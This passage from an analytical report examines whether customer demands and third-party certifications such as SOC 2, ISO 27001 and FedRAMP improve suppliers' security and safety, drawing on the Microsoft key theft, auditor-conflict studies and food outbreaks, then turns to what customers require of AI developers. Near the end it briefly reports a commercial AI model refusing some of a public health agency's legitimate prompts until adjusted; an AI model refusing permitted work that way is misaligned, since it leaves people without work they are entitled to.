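A cloud provider stores data or runs software for its customers on its own computers. A bank that moves its records there has good reason to care about security, because a break-in would hurt the bank as well as its account holders. But the bank can't easily inspect the provider. The bank's records may share machines with those of thousands of other companies, which would not want its inspectors near their data. A tour of the building would reveal little, since most weaknesses are in the software and in how staff handle passwords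 and keys. A provider with 10,000 customers could also hardly host a separate inspection for each one.

Customers therefore accept a report or certificate from someone who has inspected the provider. Customers share the inspection, as in the tanker trade, but an oil company appoints the tanker's inspector, while a cloud provider usually chooses and pays its own.

### What the certificates cover

Four schemes matter most for cloud services. The card companies' standard, PCI DSS, is older and has penalties behind it.

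| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body | A licensed accounting firm | The provider |
| ISO 27001 | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | A certification company | The provider |
| STAR | The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association | The provider itself at the first level, an outside auditor at the second | The provider |
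| FedRAMP | The US government | An outside assessment firm, then officials | The provider pays the firm, taxpayers the officials |
| PCI DSS | A council founded by five card companies | An approved assessor, or the company itself if it is small | The company that handles the cards |

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on controls that the provider itself describes. If a provider writes that it cancels employees' passwords within a day of their leaving, for example, the accountant checks this for a sample of people who left. A report can cover one or more of security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. An AICPA vice president explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that SOC 2 is "not a certification" because two companies with reports may have had quite different examinations. A customer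 who doesn't read the report can't tell which controls the accountant tested, or whether they were the important ones.

ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security. The company must list its risks, choose controls for them, justify leaving out any control on the standard's list, and audit itself regularly. The company also decides how much of its business the certificate covers, which could be a single office. As with Responsible Care certification, a certified company can have sound procedures but modest targets.

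STAR is a public register that the Cloud Security Alliance opened in 2011. At the first level, providers publish their answers to a long questionnaire about their security. Anyone can read these answers, whereas providers usually show SOC 2 reports only to customers who promise to keep them confidential. But nobody outside the provider checks the questionnaire answers at this level. The second level adds an outside audit that builds on SOC 2 or ISO 27001.

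US federal agencies require the cloud services they use to be authorized under FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program). The government created the program in 2011 so that agencies could share one review instead of each doing its own. FedRAMP gives providers less choice than the other schemes because the government specifies the controls, including hundreds for services that handle sensitive data. Even so, authorization mostly shows that a service met the listed requirements at its last assessment, and the list can omit something important.

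### The card companies' penalties

Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies require every shop and payment processor that handles card numbers to follow PCI DSS. The card companies have leverage similar to that of customers, though they are not exactly customers, because few shops could survive without taking cards. If a shop breaks the rules, the card company can charge the shop's bank, which usually passes the charge on to the shop. After a data breach, the charge may include fraud losses and the cost of new cards, so the penalty depends partly on the resulting losses and not only on paperwork.

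These penalties give companies a reason to do more than pass the assessment, but they haven't made passing a reliable sign of security. Heartland Payment Systems, an American payment processor, had passed its assessment before hackers stole the details of about 130 million cards. It disclosed the theft in 2009 and later agreed to pay up to $60 million to settle with Visa's banks. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began copying some 40 million cards at its tills.

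After a data theft, investigators often find that the victim was not following the standard at the time. They may well be right, because a company can pass an audit and become careless within months. But if investigators find this about every victim, no theft can count as evidence against the standard.

### Do certified companies suffer fewer break-ins?

It is easier to show that customers caused companies to seek certificates than that the certificates improved security. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* notes that many companies want a SOC 2 report because their contracts with business partners require one. KPMG, an accounting firm that sells these reports, says some customers use them to decide whether to start or keep doing business with a provider. In a survey by BSI (2013), which sells ISO 27001 certification, 43% of certified organisations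 reported higher sales.

Investors seem to expect a commercial benefit too. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found that share prices rose in response. This is evidence of higher expected profits, which could rise even if certification did nothing for security. Mirtsch et al. (2021) asked 125 certified German companies about their motives, the effects they had noticed and the obstacles they met. The survey had no uncertified companies for comparison, so it can't measure how many break-ins certification prevented.

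The direct evidence on break-ins is poor. PECB, a certification company, headlined a white paper with the claim that no company with ISO 27001 was among the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015. By PECB's own figures, only about 24,000 companies worldwide were certified at the end of 2014. If 1% of the companies large enough to make such a list were certified, and the list had 20 names, there would be an 82% chance of finding no certified company on it even if the certificate were useless.

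A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches, but it leaves out organisations that had none, so the sample alone can't show whether certification makes a breach less likely. Finding that 10 of the 40 were certified, for example, would be encouraging if half of all similar organisations were certified, but worrying if only a tenth were.

Nobody seems to have done a matched study of cloud providers like the one Viswanathan and colleagues did of workplace injuries. It would be difficult, because companies often hide break-ins or never notice them. Certification could even raise the number of recorded break-ins, if it makes companies keep better logs and so detect more intruders. Large companies are also more likely to have certificates and more attractive to hackers.

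Certification demands have most plausibly helped young companies that had few security controls before a customer asked for a report. A start-up that has to show an auditor which people can read its customers' data will probably find a few who shouldn't have access. The benefit is likely to be smaller for a very large company that already has a large security department, and certificates did not stop one of the most serious intrusions on record.

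### The stolen key at Microsoft

When someone signs in to cloud email, the provider issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user to the mail system. The provider signs each token with a secret key so that the system can check that the token is genuine. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and read other people's mail without their passwords.

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began forging login tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts. The hackers got into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and they downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State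 Department alone.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped doing so in 2021 after the process caused a large outage. It had no system to warn staff that an old key was still active. The key was also supposed to work only for consumer accounts. But customers had asked for one published list of the keys for both consumer and business accounts, and Microsoft did not properly update its software to tell the two kinds of key apart. Like the airlines that wanted to avoid simulator training, these customers had asked for a convenience and couldn't see the danger in how the supplier provided it.

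The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. It had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which searched a log of who had opened which emails. The alert went off in June 2023, and the department called Microsoft the same day. Only customers with a premium licence could see that log, so an agency on a cheaper plan could not have set up the same alert.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large providers had controls that could have blocked or detected the intrusion. Google, for example, replaced keys automatically where possible and kept a record of most of the tokens it issued, so it could recognise forged ones. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It soon realised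 it had no evidence for this explanation, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

Microsoft had many certifications at the time, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 reports for its cloud email. FedRAMP had also approved its Government Community Cloud for moderately sensitive information, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Microsoft could get these without deceiving anyone. The Board found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require good practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. The instructions given to the auditors at Rana Plaza had a similar gap.

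Few customers seem to have left, but Microsoft cancelled the key, fixed the flaw and, under government pressure, agreed to give more customers the detailed logs without extra charge. In November 2023 it began a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, reports seeing significant effort to repair old systems, and this report carries more weight because Joyce was a member of the Board that had criticised the company. These changes followed an embarrassing intrusion and government attention, so they are weak evidence that certification improves security. The Board wanted officials to check every year which of its recommended controls each large provider used, and to publish the names of any that refused to answer. The government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

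### An approval the government could not refuse

Microsoft also sells GCC High, a separate version of its government cloud for more sensitive data. ProPublica used internal records and interviews with seven current and former government workers and contractors to reconstruct how FedRAMP came to approve it.

The Justice Department did its own review and began using GCC High in 2020. When the product reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, according to members of the FedRAMP team, but Microsoft never gave the reviewers what they wanted, even for email alone. A former reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms Microsoft had paid to assess the product, privately admitted they couldn't get enough information to assess it properly. FedRAMP had encouraged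 such private warnings because it knew the firms might be reluctant to criticise a client in an official report.

The companies dispute much of this. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documents and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of reviewing Microsoft's GCC High, FedRAMP told the company it would have to start again. Justice Department officials took Microsoft's side. A new team looked at only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. Its main reason was that several agencies already depended on the product, so refusing approval would have disrupted their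 work.

The rules had allowed agencies to use the product while the review continued, and each new user made it less realistic to exclude the product. Moving a whole department's email and files to a different provider is far more expensive than hiring a different charter airline. The Justice Department's own vetting also missed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the department's systems, which the department learned from ProPublica's reporting in 2025. Its rules allowed only US citizens to do such work without a waiver. Microsoft says it had told Justice officials about its foreign engineers before 2020, and has since ended the practice for government systems.

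### What certificates cost small companies

Much of the work of getting a certificate is the same for a company of any size. If a certificate costs $500,000 a year in fees and staff time, that is 0.01% of sales for a provider that sells $5 billion a year, and 10% for one that sells $5 million. If customers insist on the certificate, some small providers drop out, and the large provider has fewer competitors at almost no cost to itself.

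FedRAMP has been especially hard on small companies because they usually needed a government agency to sponsor them. A large provider already has agencies as customers, but a new one has to persuade officials to spend months reviewing a product they have never used. GCC High also benefited before it was approved, because FedRAMP's public marketplace listed it as "in process", which ProPublica describes as free advertising.

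A small software company can save money by running its product on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud and relying on their approvals for the buildings and machines. This may well be safer than running its own servers, but it also sends more business to the large providers. Over time, customers may have fewer providers to choose from and less leverage over each one.

In March 2025 the government announced a reform called FedRAMP 20x. It replaces much of the written description with automated evidence that particular controls are working, and companies in the first trial did not need an agency sponsor. These changes should help small providers, and a daily automatic check can catch a mistake that an annual review would miss. But automatic checks cover only what someone has specified, so a test for old keys would have helped at Microsoft only if someone had thought to require it.

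FedRAMP also has fewer people to think of such things. ProPublica reports that it has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while it approves products at a record pace. The agency that runs it says oversight has become stronger, and that FedRAMP's job is to give federal agencies enough information to decide whether a service is safe. Oil companies use tanker inspection reports in much the same way, but they employ people to study them, and many federal agencies don't have the staff to do this.

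### SOC 2 in a hurry

A start-up whose first big customer wants a SOC 2 report will look for a fast and cheap one. Dozens of vendors now sell software that collects the evidence automatically, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and can't sign a report, so they refer clients to accountants who can. An accountant who depends on these referrals has a reason not to find problems, and experiments in other industries suggest that such incentives affect what auditors report.

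The *Journal of Accountancy* quotes an auditor who says that any five SOC 2 reports from some firms are identical apart from the client's logo. The AICPA, which publishes the journal, has an interest in this claim because its members lose business to cheaper competitors. But it also told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for the problem. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy) reports that reviewers may compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 reports if the firm looks risky, checking for identical tests and sample sizes. The AICPA planned closer monitoring from June 2026. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA has also moved into certificates for AI systems.

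The most serious allegations concern Delve, a compliance start-up that had been valued at $300 million. In March 2026 an anonymous former client, writing as DeepDelver, accused it in *Delve* (2026) of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms simply signed. Delve's founders called this a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and out-of-context screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). TechInformed reports that Delve also said independent licensed auditors issue all the final reports, and that it offered its customers free new audits. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

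If the allegations are true, some of Delve's clients may not have known that their reports were worthless. Those clients' customers would have had trouble noticing, because a purchasing department that checks only whether a report exists won't catch a bad one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may face legal consequences.

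### JPMorgan Chase asks for more

Some large customers want more than certificates. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, the head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, America's largest bank, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. Opet (2025) argued that selling software that runs on the provider's computers and is used over the internet "is quietly enabling cyber attackers". He told suppliers to put security ahead of new features and to make products secure by default. He also asked for continuous evidence that controls work, in addition to annual compliance checks.

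Banking Dive reports that Opet, JPMorgan's CISO, cited incidents at the bank's suppliers over the previous three years, and worried that so many companies rely on the same few providers that one break-in could disrupt them all. According to the headline of SC Magazine UK's *JPMorgan CISO*, Opet urged customers to reject the current ways of connecting outside software to their own systems. If enough large banks did so, suppliers would probably have to redesign their products.

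Opet's open letter does not bind suppliers, and it is hard to tell whether any of them changed a product because of it. JPMorgan can write stricter terms into its own contracts, but most smaller customers have to accept the provider's standard terms. Even JPMorgan has limited leverage when a supplier offers its software only as a cloud service, which Opet complained is often the case.

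## What made customer pressure work where it worked?

Customers changed suppliers' conduct most clearly on oil tankers and in Bangladesh's garment factories. The table compares these two cases with three in which the effect was smaller or is harder to establish. For chemicals, it covers the haulage firms that chemical companies hire, because the buyers of chemicals played so little part in Responsible Care. For aviation, it covers the American military's charter flights, because the customer's own vetting is best documented there.

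| | Chemical haulage | Oil tankers | Military charter flights | Garment factories | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was at risk | Drivers and people along the route | Crews and coastal communities | The customer's own passengers | The factories' workers | Customers and the people whose data they hold |
| How concentrated the customers were | Large chemical companies sharing one scheme | A few large oil companies, which smaller customers follow | One very large customer | More than 200 brands under one contract | Thousands, most of them small |
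| Who inspected | Independent assessors | Inspectors appointed by an oil company | The Defense Department's staff | Engineers under an independent chief inspector | Auditors the provider usually chooses and pays |
| What failure cost the supplier | Work for the stricter customers | Hire, sometimes for the whole fleet | Suspension from military flights | Orders from every brand in the agreement | Contracts for a small provider, usually little for a large one |
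| What the law added | Rules on carrying dangerous goods | Safety rules, port inspections and liability for spills | A duty on the customer to vet airlines | Little local enforcement, but courts could hold brands to their promises | A rule that federal agencies use approved services |
| Evidence of safer outcomes | Weak: fewer incidents, but no comparison group | Moderate: fewer predicted losses, but inspectors did not visit ships at random | Weak: crashes are too rare | Strong for hazards removed, weaker for deaths prevented | Weak: no good comparison of break-ins |

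### Four preconditions

In 2011 David Walters and Philip James, two British researchers on workplace safety, reviewed the literature on when customers improve their suppliers' safety. They concluded that the supplier has to depend on the customer's business, and that the two should deal with each other directly and over a long period. Someone also has to monitor the supplier and penalise failure, and public regulation should support these efforts. Walters and colleagues apply the review's conclusions in their 2016 study of shipping.

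A supplier's dependence on the customer looks close to essential, but a customer can have more leverage than its own orders would suggest. A small Chinese petrochemical company had chartered one of the tankers on which Walters, Bhattacharya and Xue sailed. The captain told them that the contract still required the ship to pass a large oil company's inspection, and that a ship that failed could not use that company's berths. Customers can also come to depend on a supplier, as American agencies did on Microsoft's government cloud. Walters, Johnstone and James point out that some suppliers are larger than their buyers and can ignore them.

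Long relationships seem to matter less than the review implies. Tanker owners often hire out their ships for short periods, but a bad inspection report stays in a database that the next customer will read. Trust may not be necessary either. One tanker manager complained of "a lot of dominance" by the oil companies, and another said "effectively they give us our wages". Direct contact seems to matter more, since the container ship's many customers rarely dealt with the people who ran it. In Bangladesh, the Accord's inspections reached the factories that sold to the brands but not the subcontractors behind them.

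A cooperative customer may get more improvement than a domineering one. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) studied thousands of audits from 66 countries and found that factories' compliance improved more when their customers took a cooperative approach to monitoring and when the auditors were highly trained. The training helped more where the approach was cooperative. They think this is because auditors teach factories how to comply. This would fit Boudreau's experiment in Bangladesh, where the threat of losing orders did little for badly managed factories.

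The best-supported finding in the review is that customer pressure needs monitoring and penalties to work. Before 2013 clothing brands monitored factories without penalising them, and Responsible Care's early codes had neither outside checks nor penalties. OSHwiki notes that the few customer initiatives with evidence of success all included supervision and control of suppliers. On tankers the penalties reach individual sailors. A second officer on a Chinese ship told researchers that the company paid a bonus of 200 yuan if the ship passed inspection and deducted 1,000 for a single "high risk" finding.

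Monitoring this intense has drawbacks. A crewman said regular maintenance stopped when the crew heard that an oil company's inspector was coming. Two sailors on the Chinese ships said standards slipped again afterwards.

### When a customer asks and when a supplier complies

Two rough conditions explain much of the table. A customer has a financial reason to demand a safety measure when:

*fall in the customer's own expected loss > cost of checking + any rise in price*

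In the earlier refinery example, the careful welding contractor charged $20,000 more and reduced the expected fire damage by $40,000. Suppose the refinery must also spend $10,000 to find out which contractor is careful. It now gains from hiring the careful one only if it would bear more than 75% of the damage itself. If ten refineries split that $10,000 cost equally, the threshold falls to 52.5%. Sharing can't bring it below 50%, because each refinery still has to pay the higher fee.

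A disaster can suddenly meet this condition by changing what customers expect to lose. The factories in Bangladesh were just as dangerous the week before Rana Plaza collapsed, but the brands had not expected to be blamed. The two factory fires of late 2012 had not changed that.

Customers need less of a shock to demand safety when they would suffer the harm themselves. Engine makers share audits of their parts suppliers without having needed a disaster like the Rana Plaza factory collapse. But exposure to the harm is not always enough. The Defense Department did a poor job of vetting the airlines that carried its own soldiers until the crash at Gander.

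The supplier's decision depends on different quantities. It has a financial reason to comply when:

*chance of being caught × share of its business at stake × its profit > cost of compliance*

Suppose a supplier makes $10 million a year in profit and would have to spend $2 million a year to comply, and an inspection has a 50% chance of catching it if it doesn't. If customers with 60% of its business would leave if it were caught, its expected loss is $3 million, so it complies. If only a customer with 10% would leave, the expected loss is $500,000, and the supplier does better by not complying. Customers who insist on compliance must together account for at least 40% of the business to make it worthwhile for the supplier.

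The calculation assumes that profit falls in proportion to lost sales and that the supplier can't replace the customers it loses. In practice, a factory with high fixed costs might lose all its profit along with 60% of its orders, while one in a booming market might lose almost nothing. The result also depends on how long the safety measure and the exclusion last. If the $2 million pays for fire doors that last five years, and exclusion would also last five years, the customer with 10% of the business succeeds because it threatens $2.5 million in profit, more than the doors cost. Customers should therefore find it easier to get a one-off repair than a permanent change in how a company works.

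The chance of being caught can matter more than the customers' share of the supplier's business. If that chance falls from 50% to 10%, the supplier can expect to lose only $1 million by not complying, even if the customers account for all of its business, so it still won't comply. Customer pressure therefore works better when a hazard is easy to see or measure. An engineer can see a lockable gate and test a ship's wiring with a meter, but no auditor noticed that Microsoft had left an old signing key active.

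### What auditors report, and who pays them

A supplier that breaks a requirement can have very little chance of being caught if its auditor needs its business. The best evidence comes from pollution audits, which went to a government regulator rather than a customer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, most of them textile factories. The state required each plant to hire a private auditor every year to measure its pollution.

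Under the rules, auditors could lose their licence for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees ($200–300). That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

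- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. At 45,000 rupees, it was high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures were closer to the engineers' earned more.

The old system was very inaccurate. Its auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% of the same plants were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit.

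The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported honestly. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that emissions fell by 28%, mostly at the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest audits might have achieved much less if it had never punished anyone.

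The researchers made the four changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. They argue that each change needed the others, because a plant could still have bribed a better-paid auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor still needed a fee that covered the measurements. Some false reporting continued even with all four changes in place.

Still, the reform was cheap, costing about $420 more per audit than plants normally paid. Gujarat began assigning auditors by software across the state in 2015. India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

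Auditors who inspect factories for customers have a similar conflict of interest. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers by one large auditing company. They compared audits of the same factory and found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the customer, paid for the audit (5.9 instead of 6.5 in an average audit). Auditors also reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the audit team had been to the factory before. They reported slightly more on surprise visits, but the difference could be due to chance.

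These effects are much smaller than the one in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things. Nobody went back to the factories to count the violations that every auditor had missed, so the 8% could be a small part of a larger problem. Short and colleagues also found that better-trained auditors reported more violations. The auditing firms they interviewed mostly chose auditors for their availability and language skills. Customers could ask for more training or a new team each time, but very few did.

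A peanut plant in Blakely, Georgia, had several of these problems at once. It belonged to the Peanut Corporation of America, which supplied Kellogg and other food companies. In March 2008 an auditor from the American Institute of Baking rated the plant "superior". According to Marler Clark's *Food safety problems slip past private inspectors*, the auditor had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that salmonella readily contaminates peanuts. The Peanut Corporation paid for the visit and knew he was coming.

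Salmonella in the company's peanut paste killed nine people and made about 600 ill, according to barfblog's *Why would anyone brag about AIB?*. A former manager said that staff thoroughly cleaned the plant only before the annual AIB inspection. AIB's standard audit cost about $1,000 and its more thorough one cost $20,000–30,000, according to the trade magazine Food Engineering. A second auditing company had given the plant 91 out of 100 in April 2008, so the problem was not limited to one unsuitable auditor.

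Supermarket News reports that Kellogg's chief executive told Congress the company had relied on AIB's audits. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the Peanut Corporation's plants in 2002 and 2006, and both times decided not to buy. Conditions may have changed between those visits and 2008, so the comparison is imperfect, but Nestlé's inspectors had no reason to please the Peanut Corporation. Nestlé's decision protected its own customers, but the Peanut Corporation kept selling to companies that had not looked as closely.

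### How price pressure works against safety

Customers can undermine their own safety requirements by bargaining hard on price. In the example above, suppose the customers push prices down until the supplier's yearly profit falls from $10 million to $5 million. The group with 60% of the business now threatens an expected loss of only $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of compliance, so the supplier has no financial reason to comply. The supplier also has less money to spend on safety, even if it wants to.

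Low prices and tight deadlines can also make work more dangerous. Walters, Johnstone and James report that sudden changes in orders and short deadlines in the food, electronics and clothing industries lead to excessive hours, more temporary workers and more subcontracting to small firms. A 1996 Australian study of child care, hospitality, transport and building found a similar pattern. Walters, Bhattacharya and Xue quote its conclusion that safety standards deteriorate in "any organisation where outsourcing has become common".

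Walters, Johnstone and James found that customers rarely do much to reward safe suppliers with more orders or higher prices, and struggle to do so even when there is a clear business case. One likely reason is that the buyers who negotiate prices and the staff who check safety have different targets. Buyers who are rewarded for low prices will probably not offer a supplier more for being safe.

Price pressure seems to have harmed safety less on tankers, because neither the owners nor the oil companies considered safety management expensive compared with an accident. Price pressure is less restrained where a supplier's failure would cost the customer little. *Effects of economic drivers on work health and safety* concludes that public and private regulation of global supply chains is generally too weak to counter these economic forces.

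### When can customers exclude a supplier together?

Customers who together account for 60% of a supplier's business have far more leverage if they act jointly, but competition law may stop them from agreeing to do so. American and European law both forbid companies from making agreements that restrain competition, and a joint refusal to deal with a supplier can count as one.

A good motive is not a sufficient defence in antitrust law. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of clothing makers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. In 1978 it rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. After that ruling, American suppliers can hardly agree on minimum prices in the name of safety, even though low prices may be part of the safety problem. Walters, Johnstone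 and James add that local groups of factories cooperating on working conditions must also comply with antitrust law.

Courts do not condemn every joint exclusion. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a purchasing cooperative had not automatically broken the law by expelling a member, and that courts should consider whether such a group has market power or controls something its competitors need. So an agreement is legally riskier if the customers dominate the market or use a safety standard to hurt a rival. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are fairly lenient towards shared sustainability standards, which can cover labour conditions. Under the guidelines, companies should develop such standards openly, leave others free to stay out, and share no more sensitive information than necessary.

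Oil companies avoid most of this risk because they share inspection reports but decide separately whether to hire the ship. But a supplier with a bad report then loses only its stricter customers, and in the example above it would ignore them if they made up 30% of its business. The Accord's brands bound themselves to exclude the same factories. The Accord published its reports and warned factories before excluding them, which would probably make it easier to defend than a secret blacklist, but lawyers would still want to examine any such agreement closely.

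### Do customers only amplify regulation?

One view of all these cases is that customers can reinforce public rules but not replace them. Walters and colleagues came close to this view in doubting that market pressure alone would have kept standards up on the container ship. James, Walters and colleagues (2015), in *Protecting workers through supply chains*, attribute the success of two construction projects partly to pressure from regulators. Hugill and colleagues cite earlier research finding that companies' promises to regulate themselves tended to have real effects only under robust government monitoring.

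Customers' checks sometimes add almost nothing to what the law requires. In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, a score of 96 out of 100. Listeria from the farm's melons then killed 30 people, according to Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*. The US Food and Drug Administration had only draft guidance on processing cantaloupes, and the audit that supermarkets relied on ignored it because it was not binding. The auditor had also advised the farm to change its packing system, and WRVO (2012) reports that these changes may have contributed to the outbreak.

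Customers have sometimes gone further than regulators. The Defense Department stopped using an airline that the FAA considered safe enough to fly, and North Sea oil companies helped introduce vibration monitoring before the law required it. The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from Bangladesh, where foreign customers got hazards removed that the government had left in place. CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* reports that, after the Jensen Farms deaths, retailers planned to make auditors take samples from food plants.

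Even in these cases, customer pressure often needed support from the law. Courts can give customers a reason to demand safety by making them pay for harm to outsiders, as French courts did to Total after the *Erika* spill. In Bangladesh, unions would have found it much harder to hold the brands to their promises once public anger faded if the Accord had not been enforceable in court.

People other than officials can also apply pressure from outside the market. Hugill and colleagues argue that journalists and campaigners can expose dangerous suppliers where government inspection is weak, and found that factories improved more under this pressure. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), another version of the study, found that factories also improved more when their customers were more sensitive to exposure. A famous clothing brand is easy to embarrass, but companies that sell mainly to other businesses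 have less to fear from the public, and their customers may need stronger legal pressure.

Customers can therefore do more than amplify regulation. They can set stricter rules than the state and enforce them faster, sometimes even where the state barely enforces anything. But they seldom do this to protect outsiders unless a court, a regulator or a public scandal makes them bear part of the outsiders' losses. Turgo and Walters, who studied the building of London's Olympic Park, cite a review that found customers rarely use their power to improve suppliers' safety.

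## What do customers now require of frontier AI developers?

Most enterprise customers ask AI developers to protect customer data and keep the service running. Few of their requirements concern severe harm to outsiders. Some customers want fewer restrictions. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its contracts after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models.

### Data, reliability and logs

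A company that connects an AI model to its files sends contracts, medical records or source code to the developer. It usually asks first whether the developer trains new models on this material, because a model can sometimes reproduce passages it was trained on. It also asks how long the developer keeps the data and who can read it. On their compliance pages, developers answer these questions largely by citing the same audit reports and certifications that cloud providers use, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

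One of the more detailed published lists of requirements is *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government. The draft barred suppliers from training models on government data. It required them to keep that data apart from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ended, and report security incidents within 72 hours. The AI system also had to summarise the steps it took to reach an answer and link to the sources it used.

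The draft also asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one. An agency that has tested one model on benefit claims can't assume that the next will make the same mistakes. Private customers commonly want similar terms, along with a promise about how often the service will be unavailable.

Demands like these have changed what developers do. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on data that customers sent through its API, unless they agreed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told CNBC that customers clearly did not want the company to train on their data. OpenAI's main competitors offer businesses similar terms. The customers would have suffered the harm themselves, and the change probably cost OpenAI little, so we would expect customer pressure to work here.

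Another change was towards fewer restrictions. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the standard commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The request was reasonable, since a public health agency may need answers that a developer would hesitate to give a stranger. But customers notice a safeguard mainly when it gets in their way, and they don't hear about it when it stops a criminal elsewhere.

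### Certificates for AI

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 say little about how a model behaves, so standards bodies and companies have developed certificates for AI.

| Certificate | What it covers | Who checks | Where it touches harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | How a company manages the AI it builds or uses | A certification company | The company must assess effects on people and society, but largely decides what to do about them |
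| STAR for AI | Security and governance of AI services | The supplier at the first level, an outside auditor at the second | The controls address theft of the model |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents, which can take actions such as issuing refunds | An outside auditor, with technical tests | The standard includes safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certification in January 2025. Like ISO 27001, it certifies a company's procedures and not its results.

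Among current customer requirements, AIUC-1 comes closest to addressing severe risks. AIUC, the start-up behind it, also helps companies insure their AI agents, so it has some reason to care whether its tests predict losses. But those losses will mostly fall on the customers. A bank that requires AIUC-1 because it fears a faulty refund agent also gets the safeguards against weapons, which benefit outsiders even though the bank wasn't thinking of them. The bank probably wouldn't object if a later edition dropped those safeguards to make the certificate cheaper.

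All three are too new for good evidence on whether they prevent incidents, and buyers have trouble telling a careful developer from one that only claims to be careful. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which used-car buyers can't spot the bad cars and so won't pay extra for a good one. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, which advocates independent certification, but the problem is real. It cites a survey of 56 venture capital investors in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

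Asking developers to disclose more may not help, because a candid developer can end up worse off than one that says little. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a developer that documents a weakness in its model reveals it to competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers.

### What suppliers tell public buyers

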